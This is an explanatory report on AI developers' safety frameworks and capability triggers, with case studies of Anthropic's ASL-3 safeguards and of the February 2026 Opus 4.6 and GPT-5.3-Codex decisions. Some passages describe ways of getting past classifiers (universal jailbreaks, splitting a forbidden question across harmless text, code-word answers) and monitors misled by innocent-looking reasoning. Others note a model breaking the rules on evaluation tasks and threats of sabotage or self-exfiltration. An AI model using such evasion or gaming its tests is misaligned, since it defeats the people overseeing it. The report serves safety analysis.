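# Can AI developers carry out the responses that capability triggers demand?

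## What a capability trigger requires a developer to do

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will handle severe risks from models it has not yet built. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and nine more companies with their own. Most of these frameworks rely on capability triggers, also known as capability thresholds. A capability trigger is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches that level, the developer must stop training, keep the model from the public, or strengthen its safeguards.

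An if-then commitment links a capability trigger to the required response. It has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay if we do not". The promise to delay matters most, because a company that promises safeguards without it can release the model anyway and finish the safeguards later.

### One commitment from start to finish

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by one of the people who developed the idea, works through a single example. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone with access. The primer therefore sets the trigger at a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically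 damaging weapon. It assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

Next the developer needs a test. Ideally, the developer would give such people basic equipment and the model, then see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would mean making the weapon. Researchers can substitute a pathogen that does not spread between humans but poses similar laboratory problems, though this is still slow and expensive. They can also put a human expert in the model's place, let volunteers consult the expert by chat, and turn the transcripts into questions for the model. Mostly, developers just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is much easier than advising on a weapon.

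If a model does badly on easy tests, the developer can rule out the trigger by arguing that the model would also fail at the harder task, but the developer learns little if the model does well. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which removes the argument that the risk is low without establishing that it is high. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A model may also look weak only because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. The primer's remedy is a buffer, which means that the developer acts when tests suggest the trigger is near instead of waiting for proof.

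If the tests show that the model has reached the trigger, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. The developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The two conditions are linked because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

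Companies have adopted looser wording. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares their biological triggers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set its trigger at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. OpenAI's High level, the lower of its two, applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so someone has to judge whether a model has reached the trigger.

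### What pausing, withholding and safeguarding involve

Developers train a large model in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a cluster of chips runs for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts a very large body of data well. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of checks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. To pause either kind of run, engineers stop updating the weights and keep the latest saved copy, from which they can resume. Unless the pause is broader, the company can use the chips for other experiments, a different model or serving customers.

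Pausing pretraining halfway leaves an unfinished model of limited use, whereas pausing an RL run usually leaves a model that staff could already use. In both cases the saved copy keeps every ability the model has gained, so a pause alone does not protect that copy from theft or misuse.

How much a pause achieves also depends on which training it covers. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not secure a model's weights to the required standard, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability, and it would check this by measuring new models during pretraining. OpenAI requires a halt to development only at its Critical level, which in biology means a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. At the High level, development may continue under security controls, and only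 deployment has to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A pause in pretraining alone would therefore allow much of this progress to continue.

Withholding a model means limiting who may use it. General release opens it to the public or to any paying customer. A developer can instead restrict it to a small group of vetted users, or offer access only through an online service that the developer can shut off. Internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built the model, is a separate decision, and a developer can keep a model from the public for months while its own staff rely on it daily. This removes the danger from malicious customers, but the model could still be stolen, behave badly, or speed up AI research faster than the company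 can oversee that research.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches a misuse trigger, an internal body must approve the safeguards before external deployment. When a model reaches a trigger for automating AI research, that body must also approve them before large-scale internal use. Ending internal deployment altogether is harsher, because the developer loses a tool for its own work as well as a product. The last resorts in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy are harsher still, because the company would replace a released model with a weaker one or delete weights it could not protect.

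Strengthening safeguards is the response that lets a company keep training and selling its models. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse and add misuse classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They also ban abusive accounts and pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Bengio and colleagues judge that classifiers of this kind are very effective against misuse but require extra computing power and still have some weaknesses. They report that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high, so developers use several layers of safeguards.

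Securing model weights means encrypting them, strictly limiting access, isolating networks, checking on insiders and having outsiders test the defences by trying to break in. The level of security needed depends on who is expected to try to steal the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it has defined in detail) covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Google DeepMind uses a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2 for its biological trigger and level 4 for full automation of AI research, and says the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

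Monitoring the model's behaviour addresses a different danger, that the model itself may act against its developer's wishes. Automated monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or look for signs of deception in its internal computation. These methods are less dependable than the filters. A model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor.

Safeguards also take time to build. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if ASL-3 safeguards were required but not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance: blocking some answers, using a weaker model for questions on one subject, or moving the model's weights to an isolated network.

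### How far the frameworks commit companies to stop

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first RSP. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, while Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four other signatories had not. The documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 to 3.4. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

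Bengio and colleagues describe if-then commitments as now a key part of these frameworks, and developers have begun to act on them. In 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early warnings or that further testing might show that the models had passed a trigger. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May.

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but its count includes even weak clauses. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the content of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is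 scored from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary), and discretionary wording such as "may consider" lowers the score. The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54 percent, which means that much of the shortfall comes from missing promises that at least one competitor has already made.

One criterion asks whether the company commits to halt development or deployment when it cannot meet the required safeguards, until it can.

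| Developer | Overall score | Commitment to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | 34% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

SaferAI gave no company more than half marks, and the four companies that got half marks all had gaps in their commitments. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level, but its promise does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's commitment was firmer on training than on deployment. Meta's promise applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could cease to apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks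 are "material and unjustifiable", and half marks seem generous for that sentence. METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, but it did count Google DeepMind, which SaferAI gave 10 percent.

The scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The grading also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 to write its framework. Still, the low marks for halting match the wording that the study quotes, and outsiders can judge only by the wording before a trigger fires.

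### Six questions for a trigger that has fired

Whether a developer can carry out its response depends on more than the text of its framework. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Was the response defined beforehand? A developer that has to invent its safeguards after the trigger fires does so with a valuable model waiting for release. Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined. No company in the SaferAI study came close to a measurable standard for deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

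2. Was it technically possible in time? Engineers can stop a training run quickly, but a good classifier or a hardened data centre takes much longer. Some safeguards are out of reach at any speed. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest level of weight security, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

3. Could the company bear the cost? Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable and warned that this may not hold at higher levels. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate users. A pause or a withheld release costs revenue, and also time against competitors.

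4. Who decided that the trigger had fired? At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's version 2.2 gave it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The less conclusive the tests, the more the outcome depends on these people, whose company stands to lose from a yes.

5. Did the response still reduce risk if rivals carried on? Good classifiers make one model safer whatever other companies do. A unilateral pause may achieve much less if a competitor soon builds the same thing. For this reason the Carnegie Endowment primer accepts escape clauses, which free a developer from its commitments when a rival without such commitments is close to building more capable models. Stelling and colleagues see a danger in standards that depend on competitors, since each company that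 lowers its own gives the others grounds to follow.

6. Could outsiders check it? Anyone with an account can probe the safeguards on a released model, but a paused run or a secured set of weights is invisible from outside. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standardised audits. All twelve companies scored zero in the SaferAI study on allowing outside evaluators to write up their findings without interference.

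## Stronger safeguards applied on time: Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The company had not established that the model had reached the trigger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its policy required the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

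The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023. It assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise.

### Test results that left the question open

Anthropic reported its tests in the system card it published with the model. The most direct test measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the Claude group 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times.

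Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The model's uplift was 2.53 times, below the lower limit. But the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 points, so that gap means little. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the trigger.

Results from other tests were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one long virology task and 72 percent on another, where a score above 80 percent counted as reaching the trigger and a score below 50 percent ruled it out. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but also that it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions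 about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model covered by the same system card, scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks. Those scores also fall in the range that calls for further evaluation, but Anthropic kept the model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic based this decision on the model's lower uplift, 1.70 times, and on Deloitte's finding that it performed much like the previous model. The decision to treat the two models differently was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

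According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next top model, Claude Opus 4, would get stronger safeguards even if the company had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and start fixing their faults. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the danger the company could not rule out was "uplifting a novice terrorist".

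### Protecting the released model from misuse

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, without saying how robust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as identifying the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain a weapon and putting "significant obstacles" along those routes. Anthropic rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every conceivable route or stopping every attempt, because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

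Anthropic had in mind a non-expert attacker who needs guidance for weeks or months and asks dozens of questions. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on question after question. The technique must also keep the answers accurate and detailed, which many jailbreaks fail to do because they confuse the model. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

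The safeguards do not address all threats equally. They are not meant to hide single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic gave less weight to an attacker who gets a good plan in one short session and then carries it out alone, although it said it was unsure how likely this was. It claimed less protection against weapons unlike those it had studied. The trigger covers four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

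The two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, are language models that can stop an answer while Claude is producing it. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses. It had a model generate example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption if the classifiers would obstruct their work. Anthropic checks who they are, how they protect their systems and whether they have followed its rules.

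The other layers are meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Slower and more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards. A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors search forums and black markets for others. Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains the classifiers on them. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though testing and installing it could take days.

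Anthropic made the modest forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would exist on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Someone who needed help for months might well have a working jailbreak some of the time, but would have to find another whenever Anthropic patched the last one.

### What the classifiers cost and what they block

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the first classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused far too many requests for everyday use. A later, more practical version needed 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. The 3,000 hours of testing did not cover that version.

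The defenses held up less well in a later public challenge on chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to answer all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

The classifiers that Anthropic prepared for Claude Opus 4 were smaller and so needed less computing power. The company reported only "moderate" extra computing for them. They blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system. When Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how well the classifiers would block new kinds of attack.

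*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two new attacks that worked against separate input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question across harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in metaphors or code words that look innocent to an output classifier that cannot see the question.

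The remedy was a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. It resisted attacks better but needed 50 percent more computation, so the team put a lighter filter in front of it. In the final design, this filter is a probe, a small calculation on the signals Claude already produces internally while writing. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier.

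| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 such weaknesses in the four designs. These counts are so low that the gain in robustness is less certain than the fall in cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had broken the design in the third row,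 but they needed substantial effort and used automated tools.

The table gives compute use relative to older classifiers, whereas the 23 percent figure from January 2025 was relative to the model itself. If the oldest design in the table also added 23 percent, the newest would add less than 1 percent.

Refusals are also rare on average. The 0.05 percent includes requests that deserved refusal, so at most one request in 2,000 is wrongly refused. Biologists probably get far more wrongful refusals than other users. In Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

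### Protecting the weights from theft

Filters protect a model only while it runs on systems the developer controls, so ASL-3 also includes a security standard for the model's weights. That standard does not cover attacks by state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or by roughly ten private groups with comparable resources.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the security team would have more time to notice.

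This last control was still preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic still listed reducing exceptions to the controls as future work. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees did. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, but the public relies on Anthropic's own statement that the finished system met the standard.

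### A narrower standard, eight days before the release

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May. Anthropic calls it a minor revision that amended a footnote. Until then, the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Under the footnote, sophisticated insiders include anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

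Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. Amateur weapon-makers become a serious danger when many people can use an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft of the weights. Also, only a few employees could steal the weights. The ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work also triggers ASL-3 security, and in that case the company worried mainly about sabotage by the model.

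Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If most engineers can request access to such systems, the change is large. The exclusion may also weaken the defence against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critics thought the argument about theft was weakest for automated research, since a rival or a hostile state could benefit from a stolen research model.

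The timing also troubled them. If Anthropic's controls already met the old standard, it had little reason to change the wording just before the standard took effect. Innocent explanations are possible. For instance, the company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. In its published reasons, Anthropic discusses the threat but doesn't explain the timing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have complied under the old wording.

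The footnote became relevant again that November, when Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The standard requires protection against corporate spies, and a senior executive at one of these companies could give a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions.

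Another Anthropic employee answered that the May revision had put this threat out of scope, because "insiders" includes people at partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka said that none of the outsiders he had consulted read the word that way. He did not think the choice was especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised something else in its policy. The employee agreed to press for clearer wording, and said the policy was probably too specific, since nobody can know years ahead which details will matter.

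Anthropic has since moved back towards the older position. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy again requires protection against insider threats, according to the online commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Why Anthropic could respond in time

Anthropic defined ASL-3 in its first policy in September 2023 and published non-binding plans for the safeguards in October 2024. The plans included real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, exemptions for vetted users, rapid repair of jailbreaks and approval by a second person for access to weights. Seven months later, when it became unclear whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the trigger, the engineers had to finish and install a system they had already designed.

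Anthropic had also given itself more discretion. In the October 2024 version of its policy, it replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 with general outcomes, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards achieved them. The standard it met in May 2025 was therefore one that it had written and interpreted itself, and whose coverage of insiders it had narrowed. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, and had not fully done so. Even so, the new classifiers made Claude much harder to misuse, and outside testers confirmed that beating them took a lot of work.

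The narrow subject also helped. Few customers ask for help with dangerous pathogens, so the classifiers could be strict without driving many customers away, and ordinary users had little reason to look for jailbreaks. Similar filters would block more legitimate work in computer security, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

Finally, Anthropic could pay for these safeguards alone. It had to fund some extra computing and a larger security staff, but it kept the model and the revenue. The safeguards reduced the danger from Claude whatever competitors did, although an attacker could still turn to a less protected model. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it made several other commitments depend on the rest of the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons among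 the measures that Anthropic will maintain regardless of its rivals.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Its safeguards also relied on classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage design in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the conversations that do. Most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the second classifier doesn't need to run on them. Anthropic later adopted two stages as well, but its first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

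## Disputed readings of test results: two releases in February 2026

In early February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming. Anthropic decided that its model had not reached a trigger for automating AI research, and OpenAI decided that one of the responses to a trigger did not apply. Critics objected to the grounds for both decisions. Anthropic's model had become too good for the tests that used to determine whether a model had reached the trigger. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a passage in OpenAI's framework meant.

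### How Anthropic ruled out automated research

A model that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that Anthropic's ways of assessing and limiting risk stop working. The company's policy at the time had two triggers for this ability. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress across the whole field.

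At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and an "affirmative case". An affirmative case is a written argument that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks, such as speeding up machine-learning code or training a small model. Opus 4.6 did well on most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On one task it made a program run 427 times faster; Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved this only with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With the standard scaffold the speedup was less than half as large, which suggested that better tools might bring out abilities the usual tests had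 missed. The model also broke the rules in two parts of the set, so its scores there should be read with some caution.

A model can score highly on short tasks without being able to do a researcher's job, which involves weeks of loosely defined work. But Anthropic concluded that its automated tests no longer helped rule out the trigger, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

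The company asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would give the model a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. Previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It set no pass mark in advance, but expected that if a model had reached the trigger, many people in most parts of the company would answer yes.

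Eleven people answered that a replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

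Respondents also estimated that the model had increased their own productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Some had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company acknowledged a "gray zone", called the case for this decision more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected that models would probably cross the threshold soon. It also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that tested it. Anthropic thought this posed little danger with this model, but a deceptive model could use such access to distort its own results.

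A different verdict would have changed little in practice. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard that AI R&D-4 required. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, so it largely carried out the response without declaring that the trigger had been met.

### Objections to the survey

METR examined the survey that spring, with access to the questions and some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the survey. The most serious fault was the answer scale, whose lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it negligible.

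The wording may also have biased people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic called the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the top that their answers were a main input to the decision. Anthropic also put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and people may find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a direct message than on a form. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never said that the chance was below 50 percent. Anthropic had discounted that answer because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". By METR's count, fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic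 to correct its report on this point.

METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge such effects well. It also thought Anthropic was ruling out the wrong thing. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans only chose the direction, research could accelerate enormously before a model had fully replaced anyone.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It drew on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. This is a difficulty for a system of triggers, because a developer has to decide before release, when there is no evidence from public use.

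The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), also thought that the release under ASL-3 was correct but that the process behind it was declining. He responded "Yikes" to a decision that rested on a staff survey, but added that every other company's system was worse.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Biological testing had the same problem earlier. Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity", where the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is low or high. Claude Opus 4 entered that zone in May 2025. More than nine months later, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy.

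The large randomized laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question, and newer models had overtaken the ones it tested by the time it ended. This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If an old model gave a lot of help, its successors probably do too, but little help from an old model is only weak evidence that a new one gives little.

It was unclear whether Opus 4.6 had reached the next trigger up, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which concerns help to people who already have expertise. The test results conflicted.

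| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Six short tasks in computational biology | Passed the lower cut-off on all six, the first Claude model to do so |
| Twenty biology PhDs plan novel work, with or without the model | About twice the score with the model, but no plan that experts broadly judged likely to succeed |
| Experts write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus | An average of 6.6 critical failures out of 18 with the model's help |
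| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Could not reliably produce designs that both worked and escaped screening |
| More than a dozen specialists probe the model | Useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently original |

Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures on the virus test as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulties people have turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. Groups using Opus 4 had averaged 8.4 failures and groups using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so the models had been getting close to the old cut-off.

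Opus 4.6 was above both cut-offs, and the change did not affect its release. But a later model will have to do much better before its result on this test counts as a warning. Even the trend is hard to interpret, because the three groups had two, four and three days for the work.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CBRN-4, mainly because experts who used it still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. The company admitted that the case was less clear than it would like, partly because it has limited access to information about who might build CBRN weapons and what they lack.

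Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a trigger, the evidence would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. The ambiguity also spoiled that plan, because a developer that is unsure whether its model has reached the trigger has a weak case. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world.

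### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three groups of tests. On puzzles from professional hacking competitions, the model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It exploited flaws in real web applications 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. The largest gain was in simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, and its predecessor completed eight.

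It was the first model to pass OpenAI's cut-offs in all three groups. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. The security company Irregular also tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could not rule this out and applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded and called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

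To meet the deployment condition in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to prove their identity.

These defences were in place at launch, but they could be bypassed. Testers spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks that defeated the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the monitor caught 78 percent of the dangerous ones, and most of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted these weaknesses because it could still detect and ban the accounts of people who got through.

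### Two readings of one framework

The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Hacking skill would help a model that was inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research, even if the model was only used internally.

The framework's wording had already drawn attention when the current version came out in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written at the time, said that the responses to a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" included misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

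In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant that they were necessary only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version.

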